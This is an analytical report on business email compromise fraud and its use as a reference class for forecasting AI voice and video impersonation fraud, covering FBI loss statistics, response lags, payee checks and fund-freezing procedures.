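# How organizations lag behind AI-enabled impersonation fraud, and what business email compromise teaches about forecasting it

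## Business email compromise, AI impersonation and how delay is measured

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal impersonates a trusted business contact, or hijacks that contact's account, to redirect or trigger a payment. The contact may be a supplier, a chief executive or a lawyer. Despite the name, the criminal may also use phone calls or video meetings. Most public figures on BEC come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI office that collects victims' reports of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) ranks BEC second among all crime types by money lost, at just over $3 billion for the year.

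AI impersonation is the use of synthetic voice, image or video to pass as a real, specific person. Criminals use it on private individuals, for instance in calls that imitate a relative in distress. They also use it on companies, where, as with a faked email, someone with authority appears to ask for money. Business email compromise (BEC) is a useful precedent because criminals developed it without AI, and it is old enough that there are records of both the crime and the response.

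### One payment, step by step

Tarn Valley Pumps is a fictional company of ninety people that buys castings from an overseas foundry. Ruth runs the company, and Daniel keeps the books and sends the wire transfers.

The fraud starts with research. In *Business E-mail Compromise* (January 2015), a public warning, the FBI said it largely did not know how criminals pick their victims, but it did know that they study a company before asking for anything and can tell who handles wire transfers and what the procedure is. Fake requests often arrived while the executive was travelling. For example, a criminal learns that Daniel sends the money and that Ruth, the executive, flies out on Monday, then gets into Ruth's mailbox. Companies can make this harder by requiring a second login factor for email and putting less detail online about who does what, but a criminal who fails to get into the mailbox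 can still write from an address that looks almost the same.

On Tuesday Daniel gets an email from Ruth's account saying that Tarn Valley is buying a small competitor and that he should wire a $180,000 deposit to a company called Northmere Holdings. The sum is ordinary for the firm. A call-back check, which means confirming a payment request by contacting the requester on a number already on file, would stop the fraud. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* advises using previously known numbers, never the ones in the request. BrokeAndBroker's *FBI Warns About Business Email* reprints the bureau's account of a loss that a call before the transfer would have prevented. An accountant wired more than $737,000 to a bank in China on emailed instructions. The next day the chief executive happened to phone about something else, she mentioned the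 transfer, and he told her he had never sent the email.

So the criminal has to prevent that conversation. The email to Daniel adds that the purchase is confidential and that he must not discuss it with anyone. The FBI's *Internet Crime Complaint Center's (IC3) Scam Alerts* (2014) noted that companies usually discovered the fraud when their own fraud detection raised an alert or when executives talked to each other, and secrecy delays those conversations. The answer is to require a call-back for every payment to a new account, under a rule that even the chief executive cannot waive. A demand for secrecy then becomes a reason to call. FinCEN's *Advisory to Financial Institutions on E-Mail Compromise Fraud Schemes* (2016), which the US Treasury's financial crime unit wrote for banks, lists the words "Urgent," "Secret" and "Confidential" among its red flags.

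Daniel approves the payment, so this is authorized payment fraud, in which criminals deceive the victim's own staff into approving a transfer. FinCEN describes such an employee as "unintentionally authorizing" a transfer that it elsewhere calls unauthorized. In account takeover, by contrast, the criminal logs in to the bank account and moves the money himself. At Tarn Valley, the bank sees its real customer behaving normally. A second approver could still stop the payment, but only by checking something Daniel didn't, because the same email could deceive her too.

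In a payee-name check, a bank compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the European procedure. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank, which answers match, close match, no match or verification not possible, and the payer sees the answer before the money is sent. According to the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation* page, banks in the euro area have had to offer the check free of charge since October 2025, and those in other EU countries have until July 2027. The Federal Reserve's *Payee Name Verification* is a service that American banks may choose to pay for, and it initially searched twelve months of past transactions. RedCompass Labs' *6 ways to future-proof for FedNow's latest update*, a consultancy's sales-minded but useful comparison, notes that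 this leaves a gap because an account receiving its first payment has no history to search.

Even the European check might not help Daniel. He typed "Northmere Holdings", and if an accomplice opened the account in that name, his bank would report a match. The FBI noted in 2015 that people who move money for these criminals sometimes open business accounts for fake corporations. If the criminal had posed as the foundry and sent "new bank details", Daniel would have typed the foundry's name and his bank would have reported no match. The check should therefore work much better against a false supplier than against a false boss. British experience supports this. RedCompass Labs, citing the banking trade body UK Finance, reports that name checks and on-screen warnings have pushed payment redirection to a record low, while total fraud losses in the UK rose 4 percent in 2025.

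The money goes to a money mule, a person who passes on stolen funds for someone else. Many mules are victims themselves, recruited through romance or job scams, and they forward the money quickly, often abroad. Wires are often irrevocable, so the remaining remedy is a freeze, in which the receiving bank blocks the account before the money leaves it. FinCEN had more success when victims reported within 24 hours. Since 2018, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team has contacted receiving banks to request freezes and, when it has the information, followed the money to the next account, or "second hop". In 2025 the team took up 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 percent. That figure covers several kinds of fraud and only the cases the team pursued, so the average BEC victim may well do worse.

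Freezing an account can also protect the next victim. In March 2025 an older Missouri resident who was closing on a property wired more than $1.3 million on instructions that seemed to come from the title company. The FBI team got the account frozen and learned that its owner had fallen for a different scam and had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. In April a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account and questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money.

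### How the fraud changed between 2010 and 2015

Daniel's case is one of several versions. The FBI's *2015 Internet Crime Report* lists the main ones in the order in which victims reported them.

The 2010 complaints came from American businesses with long-standing suppliers in Asia. Criminals used faked emails, intercepted faxes or phone calls to tell them to send invoice payments to a new account. Victims typically discovered the fraud when the real supplier delivered the goods and asked for its money. The FBI's early name for this was the "man-in-the-email scam". Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Issues Warning on 'Man-in-the-E-mail' Fraud Attacks* describes three Seattle-area companies that together lost about $1.65 million after messages claimed that an internal audit required payment to a different account.

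In 2013 victims began to report requests from the hacked or spoofed accounts of their own chief executives and finance chiefs. This version, which caught Daniel, relies on a boss's authority instead of a supplier's credibility. In 2014 criminals were breaking into employees' personal mailboxes and sending payment requests to vendors in the contact lists. The employee's company might hear nothing until a vendor followed up on an invoice. In 2015 people posing as lawyers began phoning or emailing to demand secret or urgent transfers.

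Older versions of the fraud continued as new ones appeared. Complaints from businesses with international suppliers, the original target, rose 50 percent in 2016. A variant also appeared that year in which the fake executive asked for employees' tax forms instead of money. The FBI heard from victims who had recognized and avoided the ordinary payment fraud but then fell for this one. Staff seem to learn to spot a particular trick more readily than they learn to verify requests. This matters for AI impersonation because it changes the trick while the request stays much the same.

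### What a cloned voice or a borrowed face adds

In the older versions, the criminal could imitate Ruth's writing but couldn't talk to Daniel as Ruth. The fake lawyer was one way around this, because Daniel had never heard the lawyer's voice.

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate speech that sounds like them. U.S. Bank tells its customers that three to ten seconds of good audio can be enough for a convincing copy, and that longer recordings improve it. Software then reads out whatever the criminal types. Live face replacement tracks the criminal's facial movements on camera and redraws them as someone else's face, quickly enough for a video call. Both techniques produce deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered videos, images or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they did not.

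Early uses were cruder than that. In its February 2022 notice on virtual meeting platforms, *Business Email Compromise*, the FBI described criminals who used a hijacked executive account to invite staff to a video meeting, where they showed a still picture of the chief executive with no sound or with deepfake audio. They blamed a faulty connection and gave the payment instructions by chat or email, so the fake had to convince staff only briefly. Companies have since lost money to more capable fakes, and the FBI (2025) has traced AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior US officials back to at least 2023.

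A voice or a face used to count as proof of identity because hardly anyone could fake one on demand, though a good mimic could imitate a few famous people. Companies didn't have to write a voice check into their payment procedures, because people recognize familiar voices without trying and staff made the check anyway.

The FBI's 2015 advice to verify large transactions by telephone implicitly relied on two protections: the number led to the right person, and the voice confirmed it. Voice cloning removes the second protection but not the first. If Daniel dials the mobile number the company has always had for Ruth, he still has good evidence that he is speaking to her. If someone who sounds like Ruth calls Daniel, he has almost none, and a call that seems to confirm a suspicious email he has just received is worse than no call. Known numbers are not perfect either, since the FBI's current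 definition of BEC includes compromised phone numbers and meeting applications alongside email accounts.

AI can also write the emails, which makes the statistics harder to interpret. The FBI tags complaints as AI-related if their text refers to artificial intelligence, and the tag first appeared in its figures for 2025. U.S. Bank presents the more than 22,000 complaints with this tag as scams that used AI-generated voice or video. The tag is much broader, since it covers any complaint that mentions AI, including one about text written by a chatbot. It also misses scams in which the victim never suspected that the voice was synthetic and so didn't mention AI.

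### Measuring how late a response is

Response lag is the time from the first known cases of a fraud to a given response. It takes five dates to measure:

1. First known cases: the earliest incidents that victims or authorities identified as this fraud, even if they did so years later.
2. First public warning: the earliest notice from a public body that describes the fraud to potential victims.
3. First separate count: the point at which official statistics list the fraud under its own heading.
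4. First dedicated countermeasure: the first team, service or rule built mainly for this fraud.
5. Wide use of controls: the point at which most exposed organizations apply a check that would stop it.

Subtracting the date of the first known cases from each of the other dates gives four lags. The lags can differ a lot, since a government can warn early and build nothing for years.

The hardest part of measuring delay is choosing the starting date, and the FBI's own documents give several for BEC. The 2015 annual report dates the first complaints to 2010. The January 2015 warning draws on complaint data going back to 2009 but says that IC3 began tracking the fraud on 1 October 2013, and the notice that BrokeAndBroker reprinted has complaints beginning that October. The dates probably differ because victims complained for years before anyone sorted their complaints into a category. CIO reported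 that the FBI's Seattle office warned local businesses in December 2013, which was three to four years after the 2010 date but only two months after the October 2013 one. The earlier date is fairer, because counting from when an agency began tracking a fraud will always make the agency look quick.

Even 2010 is probably too late a start date for business email compromise. The FBI estimated in 2015 that only about 15 percent of American fraud victims report to law enforcement, so the first known case is unlikely to be the first. Lags measured from known cases therefore understate the real delay, and the bias may be worse for AI impersonation because the victim has to notice the fake as well as the theft.

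The FBI publishes two measures of loss that are not comparable. Adjusted loss is the amount its analysts record after reviewing a complaint. Exposed loss, which is larger, adds actual and attempted losses together. Loss totals also draw on different sources. In the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notice subtitled "The $50 Billion Scam", the headline exposed loss for October 2013 to December 2022 includes police data and bank filings from around the world, and about $19 billion of it comes from victims' complaints to IC3.

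The date of wide use is the hardest to fix, because nobody has set a threshold for it. Where there is a legal deadline, it helps. October 2025 is a reasonable date for payee-name checks in the euro area, though it marks when banks had to offer the check and doesn't measure how many payers act on a "no match". Call-back checks depend on habits inside companies, so only surveys can show when they came into wide use.

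Victim firms lag when they know about the call-back check but don't make it. Banks lag when they carry out odd instructions without questioning them, though by the end of 2016 some were already holding international wires for longer to verify them. Police lag partly because individual losses are small. In 2013 the FBI began Operation Wellspring to pass internet fraud cases that fall below the usual federal threshold to state and local officers.

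When regulators are involved, it can be hard to tell who is causing the delay. European lawmakers made the payee-name check compulsory. In the United States, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, has urged the Federal Reserve to support such a check and has asked for standard fraud categories. Banks have an interest in someone else building the system, but the complaint has some merit, since the Federal Reserve was still presenting its own service as new at the start of 2026.

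Statisticians can also lag behind fraud. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) dates the bureau's first AI figures to April 2026, a little over four years after the FBI warned companies about deepfake audio in fake meetings. This lag can add to the other delays, because a bank or a finance director will struggle to justify spending on a fraud that no one has counted.

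Two more terms matter for turning lags into forecasts. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new one will go. BEC is an obvious candidate for AI impersonation because it involves the same victims, wire transfers and money mules. But it is only one case, and it may overstate the delay, since the call-back check and the freeze already exist and the second response ought to be faster. A diffusion curve is the S-shaped path by which a new method spreads through a population, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as it runs out of new users. The harm from a lag depends on where it falls on that curve, since three years of delay while a handful of criminals are experimenting does far less damage than one year on the steep part.

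## Loss reports: the growth of business email compromise from 2010 to 2025

Placing BEC on a diffusion curve requires a yearly count, and the FBI is almost the only body that has published one for long enough. Its annual IC3 reports list the number of complaints and the adjusted loss for every type of internet crime, and they give both figures for BEC from 2015 onward. There are no yearly figures for 2010 to 2013, before the FBI tracked the fraud separately.

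In the table below, the figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the FBI's 2025 report, and most of the others come from the FBI's report for the year in question. Two of the losses are second-hand. The 2014 loss comes from WeLiveSecurity (2018), the news site of the security company ESET. The 2019 loss, nearly $1.78 billion, comes from Sophos' *FBI* (2020), a security vendor's summary of the FBI's 2019 report.

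| Year | Complaints | Adjusted loss | Change in loss | Average loss per complaint | Share of all losses reported to IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | $226 million | – | – | 28% |
| 2015 | 7,837 | $246.2 million | +9% | $31,400 | 23% |
| 2016 | 12,005 | $360.5 million | +46% | $30,000 | 27% |
| 2017 | 15,690 | $676.2 million | +88% | $43,100 | 48% |
| 2018 | 20,373 | $1,298 million | +92% | $63,700 | 48% |
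| 2019 | 23,775 | about $1,780 million | +37% | $75,000 | 51% |
| 2020 | 19,369 | about $1,800 million | +1% | $93,000 | 43% |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2,947 million | +18% a year since 2020 | $137,100 | 24% |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2,770 million | −6% | $129,200 | 17% |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3,047 million | +10% | $123,000 | 15% |

The table skips 2021 and 2022, so the growth rate shown for 2023 is a yearly average. The FBI rounded the 2020 loss, and it tends to round down (it described the 2018 loss of $1,298 million as "over $1.2 billion"), so growth in 2020 may have been a few percentage points higher than 1 percent.

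### Twelve-fold in ten years

Adjusted losses rose 12.4-fold, from $246.2 million in 2015 to $3,046.6 million in 2025, or about 29 percent a year, compounded.

A total like this can grow because more victims complain or because each complaint involves more money. The two effects multiply:

- Complaints: 24,768 ÷ 7,837 = 3.2
- Average loss: $123,005 ÷ $31,418 = 3.9
- Total loss: 3.16 × 3.92 = 12.4

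Larger losses per complaint therefore contributed slightly more to the increase than additional complaints did. US consumer prices rose by a little over a third in the same period, so the 12.4-fold increase is about nine-fold in constant dollars.

The split between more victims and larger average losses depends heavily on the starting year, and 2015 is an unusual one. The rise in average loss since then therefore does not show that criminals learned to ask for more. Kerner (2015), in *Spam Campaign Business E-mail Compromise Pilfers $215 Million*, reported the FBI's January 2015 warning that 2,126 victims in 45 countries had lost $215 million between October 2013 and the start of December 2014. That is about $101,000 each, more than three times the 2015 average. Measured from that period to 2025, the number of victims rises 11.7-fold and the average loss only 1.2-fold, so nearly all the growth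 comes from additional victims.

The threefold gap is far too large to be explained by the early figures covering fourteen months, or by the FBI possibly having adjusted them differently. A more likely explanation is that the FBI issued two public warnings about BEC in 2015, and companies began to report small losses and failed attempts that they would otherwise have kept quiet about. Such reports lower the average, which divides total losses by all complaints, including those from people who lost nothing. Across all crimes in 2015, only 44 percent of the people who complained to IC3 reported any loss. The FBI does not give that percentage for BEC alone, so nobody outside the bureau can tell how much of the later rise in the average reflects bigger thefts and how much reflects fewer reports of near misses.

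### The steep part of the curve

Losses from business email compromise grew fastest in 2017 and 2018, nearly doubling each year. Those two years account for about half of the decade's proportional growth. The FBI's first complaints date from 2010, so the fastest growth came seven to eight years later.

Losses grew for different reasons in different years. In 2016 complaints rose 53 percent and the average loss fell slightly, so all the growth came from more victims reporting. In both 2017 and 2018 complaints rose about 30 percent and the average loss rose by nearly half. Real estate fraud may explain part of the rise in the average. The FBI's *2017 Internet Crime Report* noted that criminals had heavily targeted real estate that year, and a house purchase is one of the few occasions when an ordinary person wires a very large sum to a stranger. The average rose in 2018 even though the FBI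 saw more cases in which someone posing as a boss asked an employee to buy several gift cards, and those requests are presumably small compared with an invoice.

Complaints stopped growing around 2019. There were 23,775 that year and 24,768 in 2025, with a dip in between. Total losses kept climbing through 2023 because the average loss per complaint kept climbing. From 2023 to 2025, total losses rose only 3 percent, less than inflation, and the average fell by a tenth.

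BEC complaints could have levelled off because BEC did, or because victims became less likely to report it. The total number of complaints to IC3 helps to distinguish these explanations. It rose 3.5-fold, from 288,012 in 2015 to 1,008,597 in 2025, and BEC complaints grew no faster over the decade as a whole. Between 2015 and 2018, however, BEC complaints rose 160 percent while all complaints rose 22 percent, which raised BEC's share of the total from 2.7 to 5.8 percent. From 2018 to 2025, BEC complaints rose by about a fifth while all complaints nearly tripled, and BEC's share fell to 2.5 percent.

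The surge in BEC losses and the later levelling-off both look real. It seems unlikely that companies became less willing to report BEC, because from 2018 a prompt complaint could get a stolen payment frozen. The reason losses levelled off is less clear. Better controls may have helped, or criminals may have moved to something more profitable, such as investment fraud, which was growing very quickly at the time.

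In forecasting AI impersonation, one year of slow growth early in a series is weak evidence that rapid growth is over, particularly when new versions of the fraud are still appearing. At the start of 2016, more than five years after the first complaints, a forecaster could reasonably have judged that BEC was maturing, because losses had risen only 9 percent in the previous year. Losses then rose more than fivefold in three years.

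AI does not explain much of this growth so far. Complaints that mention AI account for about 1 percent of the BEC losses for 2025, the only year for which the FBI has published that figure.

### Was it ever dominant?

In 2015, BEC topped the FBI's table of losses with 23 percent of the total, only slightly ahead of romance fraud at 19 percent. BEC was dominant from 2017 to 2019, when it accounted for about half of all reported losses. In 2017, victims lost more than three times as much to BEC as to romance fraud, which again ranked second. Investment fraud, in which criminals persuade people to put money into fake or misleading schemes, was a minor category that year at $97 million.

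BEC was still the costliest crime in the FBI's *2020 IC3 Report*, but by 2023 investment fraud had overtaken it, with losses of $4.57 billion against $2.95 billion. This most likely happened in 2022. Investment fraud losses grew 44 percent between 2023 and 2024. If they also grew 44 percent in each of the two previous years, they were about $2.2 billion in 2021, too close to BEC losses to tell which was larger, and about $3.2 billion in 2022, more than BEC cost even in 2023.

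The FBI's brochure lists 2025 losses of $20.877 billion for all crimes, including $8.6 billion for investment fraud and $3 billion for BEC. Most of the investment money, $7.2 billion, went to cryptocurrency schemes, many of them run by organized groups in Southeast Asia. Between 2019 and 2025, BEC losses rose 71 percent while all other reported losses rose about tenfold, so BEC's share of the total fell from half to 15 percent. BEC may not stay in second place for long, because losses to fake technical support more than doubled in two years and reached $2.1 billion in 2025.

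The overall ranking is less relevant to a finance director, because investment and romance fraud mostly hit people spending their own money. Among the crimes that mainly hit organizations, BEC has by far the largest losses in these figures, compared with $435 million for data breaches and $32 million for ransomware in 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates BEC's cost to organizations, because the FBI now includes home buyers and other individuals in the category and does not publish a separate figure for businesses.

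Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has a much higher public profile than BEC. Yet by the FBI's figures, BEC cost 152 times as much as ransomware in 2015 and 94 times as much in 2025. The ransomware figure should also be treated with caution.

Those ratios are only rough, because the FBI's ransomware losses are incomplete. In a footnote to its *2018 Internet Crime Report*, the bureau explained that they leave out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and the cost of outside specialists who clean up afterwards. Some victims give no loss figure, and others report directly to an FBI field office, which keeps them out of IC3's count. The 2025 figures average about $9,000 per ransomware complaint, which is implausibly low as the typical cost to an organization that has lost access to its files. An adjusted loss captures the damage from BEC fairly well because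 most of it is the stolen payment, but the ransom may be the smaller part of the damage from ransomware, and many victims never pay one.

The ransomware complaint counts are no more reliable. Krebs on Security's *FBI* (2017), a post on the 2016 figures, cited the year's 2,673 ransomware complaints as a sign of how rarely victims report. The number fell by a third in 2017, the year the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world. BEC almost certainly takes more money directly out of bank accounts than ransomware does, but we can't tell from these reports which costs organizations more in total.

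### Why the yearly totals are rough

People often correct for under-reporting with the FBI's 15 percent estimate, which is poorly suited to business email compromise. Dividing the 2025 loss by 0.15 gives roughly $20 billion, but the estimate covers every kind of fraud and measures the share of victims who report, not the share of dollars lost. The FBI took the figure from a web page of the US Attorney's Office in western Washington, repeated it in its 2016 report, and dropped it from the same passage a year later. A company that has lost $2 million probably reports more often than someone who has lost $200 on an online purchase, because its insurers and auditors ask questions and it has good reason to want the FBI's help quickly. Embarrassment makes companies less likely to report, but nobody knows by how much.

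The category also widened. In 2015 the FBI defined BEC as a fraud on businesses, meaning groups of two or more people, and counted fraud on individuals separately as email account compromise (EAC). It began tracking EAC that July and recorded 281 complaints and just over $11 million in losses by the end of the year. Because the two frauds had become so similar, the FBI decided to treat them as one crime type from 2017, though the table in its *2016 Internet Crime Report* already combined them. Later reports added new versions as they appeared. The FBI's *2019 Internet Crime Report* describes a rise in payroll diversion, in which a criminal poses as an employee and asks the payroll department to send the next salary to a new account. The 2025 definition also includes compromised phone numbers and virtual meetings.

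The 2015 report also contains two totals for BEC. The table lists 7,837 complaints and $246.2 million in adjusted losses, while the text lists 7,838 complaints and more than $263 million in adjusted losses. The FBI does not explain the gap. A single complaint worth about $17 million would account for both differences, but that is only a guess. The table is the better choice for a long series because the later figures come from equivalent tables.

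Adding EAC to the larger 2015 total, to match the later category as closely as possible, gives about 8,100 complaints and $274 million in losses. From that base, losses grew 11.1-fold by 2025, or 27 percent a year, instead of 12.4-fold, or 29 percent a year. The merger and the choice between the two 2015 totals therefore barely change the growth rate. The broader widening of the category could matter more, but its effect can't be removed because the FBI does not publish losses for each version of the fraud.

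Another change in method may instead understate the growth in BEC losses. In 2015 one complaint could belong to several crime types, and the losses in that year's table add up to $1.24 billion, 16 percent more than the actual total. Some of the money in the BEC row therefore appears in other rows too. By 2025 the FBI assigned each complaint a single type, and under that rule the 2015 figure for BEC might have been lower. Analysts may also be reviewing complaints less closely than they did. The FBI wrote in 2015 that an analyst reviewed each complaint, but in 2025, with more than three times as many complaints, it wrote that analysts review them "as appropriate."

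The FBI also revises its figures. It put total losses for 2016 at $1.33 billion at the time and at $1.5 billion three years later. In the extreme case that the whole difference were BEC, 2016 would replace 2018 as the year of fastest growth, with losses more than doubling, but the fivefold rise between 2015 and 2018 would not change. The early BEC figures also shifted. The January 2015 warning gave a figure of $215 million for fourteen months, while the later figure for calendar 2014 alone is $226 million, presumably because more complaints came in or analysts moved old ones into the category.

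A few very large cases can also have a big effect on the totals. In 2014, across all crimes, the median loss among people who reported one was $530 and the average was $6,472, according to the FBI's report for that year. In 2015 the 1,648 people and companies that lost more than $100,000 made up 0.6 percent of complainants but 57 percent of the losses. West Virginia ranked eighth among the states that year, losing $23.3 million in about a thousand complaints. In 2016 it had slightly more complaints but lost $2.6 million, so one or two enormous frauds probably explain the 2015 figure. BEC losses are larger still, so a change of 6 or 10 percent from one year to the next may come down to a few dozen cases. The dip in 2024 and the rise in 2025 are therefore not good evidence that the fraud itself declined and then recovered.

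Occasionally a figure looks wrong. The 2018 report lists about 100 complaints of payroll diversion with reported losses totaling $100 million, or about $1 million each, for a fraud that redirects people's wages. The total may be a misprint, or one or two victims may have entered absurd amounts. Either way, it shows why the adjusted figures, despite their faults, are safer to use than the amounts victims first entered.

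### The much larger exposed losses

The FBI's best-known figures for BEC, the $5 billion and $50 billion in the titles of its public notices, are cumulative totals of exposed losses. Such totals can only go up, so the tenfold increase between the notices does not measure how fast the fraud grew.

The adjusted losses for 2014 to 2020 add up to about $6.4 billion. If the losses for 2021 and 2022 each fell between the 2020 and 2023 figures, they add another $3.6 billion to $5.9 billion, for a rough total of $10 billion to $12 billion. The exposed loss from IC3 complaints alone, over almost the same period, was about $19 billion, which is one and a half to two times as large because it includes attempts and unadjusted claims. The $50 billion headline figure is four to five times the adjusted loss.

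Exposed loss is a reasonable guide to how much criminals are trying to steal, including money that a bank stopped in time. Adjusted loss is a better basis for estimating what delay costs, because a failed attempt costs the victim little. Mixing the two measures is a serious mistake. For example, comparing an exposed total for BEC with an adjusted total for ransomware or AI-related fraud would make BEC look several times more important than it is.

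### A check against Britain

These figures all come from one country's complaint form. IC3 accepts reports from abroad, and victims outside the United States accounted for almost $1.6 billion, or about 8 percent, of the losses in 2025. But only 4,106 of that year's complaints came from the United Kingdom, so most British victims clearly don't use the form.

UK Finance uses figures from banks, which may hear from customers who would never file a police report. RedCompass Labs found a record low for payment redirection in those figures, at a time when the FBI's BEC total was close to its highest level. The two categories don't match exactly, since the FBI's also includes criminals posing as the victim's boss. One falling UK category is also a weak check on a ten-year American series.

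Even so, the difference in direction is informative, because British banks check payees' names and most American banks did not while BEC was growing. The American curve probably shows how this fraud grew in a country where criminals could direct payments to almost any account under almost any name. Using it to forecast AI impersonation in Britain or the euro area would probably overstate losses from fake suppliers. It would be a better guide to losses from cloned bosses, because a name check does little against them.

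## Official records: how banks, police and regulators responded to business email compromise

British banks began checking payees' names in 2020. By then American companies had been complaining about BEC for ten years, and most American banks still had no such check. US officials had meanwhile published warnings, asked banks to report the fraud, opened two channels for freezing stolen money and told listed companies to review their own controls. Each step has a date, so the response lag can be calculated once there is a starting point.

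The FBI dates the first complaints to 2010 but gives no month. The lags below start from the middle of that year, so each could be off by up to six months in either direction. The lags in the last column start from October 2013, when the FBI began to track BEC separately.

| Date | Response | Years since mid-2010 | Years since October 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | FBI begins separate tracking | 3.3 | 0 |
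| December 2013 | FBI's Seattle office warns local businesses | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| June 2014 | FBI alert renames the "man-in-the-email scam" | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| January 2015 | FBI warning with victim and loss totals | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 2015 | Treasury program starts pursuing money sent abroad | about 5 | about 2 |
| September 2016 | Treasury advisory to banks | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| February 2018 | FBI's Recovery Asset Team | 7.6 | 4.3 |
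| June 2018 | Operation WireWire arrests | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| October 2018 | SEC report on defrauded listed companies | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| July 2019 | Updated Treasury advisory | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| March 2026 | Fraud monitoring rules on one US payment network | 15.7 | 12.5 |

Measured from 2010, it took a little over three years for business email compromise to be counted separately and for the first warning about it to appear. The first dedicated countermeasure took about five years, and a requirement that American banks look for this kind of fraud took nearly sixteen.

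### Warnings, reports and arrests

The quiet years before October 2013 are the hardest to explain. IC3's *Scam Alerts* (2014), which introduced the new name in June 2014, reported that the complaint center had been receiving such complaints for "more than a year", so its staff had probably not yet connected them with the ones from 2010. This may be because the fraud went by seven names, which made it hard to count. The FBI's January 2015 warning listed three older names for the supplier version, including "The Supplier Swindle", and four for the version with a fake executive. The bureau said it chose the new name to emphasize the business angle and to avoid confusion with an unrelated scam.

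In the same warning, the bureau predicted with high confidence that the 2,126 victims and $215 million in losses it had counted would both rise. Banks did not get their own advisory until a year and a half later, when FinCEN listed red flags and asked them to write "BEC FRAUD" in the suspicious activity reports they were already legally required to file, which made the cases searchable.

FinCEN published the results three years later in its *Updated Advisory on Email Compromise Fraud Schemes Targeting Vulnerable Business Processes* (2019). Banks filed just under 500 BEC reports a month in 2016 and more than 1,100 a month in 2018, while attempted thefts rose from $110 million a month to over $300 million. Some of that increase may come from labelling, since banks had no standard term before September 2016. But the average attempted theft per report also rose, from about $220,000 to about $270,000,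 which a change in labelling would not obviously cause.

In June 2018, police arrested 42 people in the United States, 29 in Nigeria and three elsewhere in Operation WireWire. According to FinCEN, the authorities seized nearly $2.4 million and disrupted or recovered about $14 million in wire transfers. Together, these sums equal little more than 1 percent of the BEC losses victims reported to the FBI for 2018. The arrests may have deterred other criminals, but the fraud kept growing in 2019.

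In October 2018, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, reported on its investigation of nine companies whose staff had wired money or paid fake invoices because of fraudulent emails. Journal of Accountancy's *SEC issues cyberfraud alert* puts the total losses at nearly $100 million. Every company lost at least $1 million, two lost more than $30 million, and little of the money was recovered. The SEC had investigated whether the companies broke securities law by having weak accounting controls. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2018) reported that the SEC brought no charges but published a caution to all public companies. This made BEC a concern for auditors and boards as well as IT departments, eight years after the first complaints.

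### How a freeze works

A freeze works only if someone reaches the receiving bank before a mule moves the money on. The steps below draw on IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* and *International Kill Chain Process* and, for the last step, a FinCEN fact sheet (2026).

1. The victim asks its own bank to recall the payment and to supply a letter of indemnity, which protects the receiving bank if the recall turns out to be a mistake.
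2. The victim files a complaint with IC3 that gives the account numbers, the banks, the date and the amount.
3. IC3's software passes viable complaints to the Recovery Asset Team, whose staff check that each one is complete and meets the program's thresholds.
4. If the money went to an American account, the team asks a designated contact at the receiving bank to freeze it, and tells the local FBI office what the bank answers.
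5. If the money went abroad, the team alerts FinCEN and the FBI's office for that country. FinCEN then contacts its foreign counterpart, which decides under its own law whether to stop the money and send it back.

FinCEN can only encourage a foreign authority to act, and it says it is most likely to succeed when law enforcement learns of the wire within 72 hours. In 2019, meeting that deadline was a condition of using the international channel. ALTA's *Hit by Wire Transfer Fraud?* (2019), a notice from the trade body for American title insurers, lists the other conditions: the wire had to be international and worth at least $50,000, and the bank had to have sent a recall notice over SWIFT, the messaging network for cross-border payments. The average BEC complaint in 2015 involved about $31,000, so many victims would not have met the minimum. IC3 still applies thresholds, though its description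 of the process gives no amounts.

The international channel opened in 2015, when criminals were sending most of the money to banks in China and Hong Kong. The FBI set up its domestic team in February 2018. By 2019, FinCEN reported that most cases began with a transfer to an account inside the United States, and it thought criminals were probably exploiting American mule networks. So for up to three years, the dedicated countermeasure covered only international transfers while criminals were shifting to domestic ones, although nobody has shown that the freezes caused this shift.

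| Freeze requests | Cases | At stake | Frozen | Share | Average at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, February–December 2018 | 1,061 | $257 million | $193 million | 75% | $242,000 |
| Domestic, 2025 | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | $233,000 |
| International, 2025 | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | $1,015,000 |
| All, 2025 | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% | $298,000 |

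The 2018 row comes from that year's FBI report, and the international row is the 2025 total minus the domestic figures.

The domestic success rate fell by 14 percentage points in seven years while the caseload more than tripled. A change in the mix of frauds could explain the fall. The FBI set the team up for BEC, which used to make up most of its cases, but it reports that requests involving fake technical support and account takeovers rose in 2025. A single account takeover can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different banks, which are much harder to chase than one wire. Of the 642 cases where the victim was 60 or older, 104 were BEC and 360 were technical support scams or account takeovers. Criminals may also have learned to empty accounts faster. The FBI doesn't publish a success rate for BEC alone.

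The team also reaches few victims. Even if all 3,900 cases had been BEC, they would have made up fewer than one in six of the year's BEC complaints.

Victims have so far recovered only part of the money that was frozen. Since 2015 FinCEN's international program has helped stop $1.8 billion and recover just over $1 billion, for 5,790 victims. Between January 2025 and April 2026 it stopped $268 million, including $120.5 million from BEC, and recovered $157 million across all frauds, or 59 percent of what it stopped. If that share also holds for the international freezes of 2025, victims would get back about 30 cents of each dollar at stake. The eventual figure could be higher, because some cases are probably still in foreign courts.

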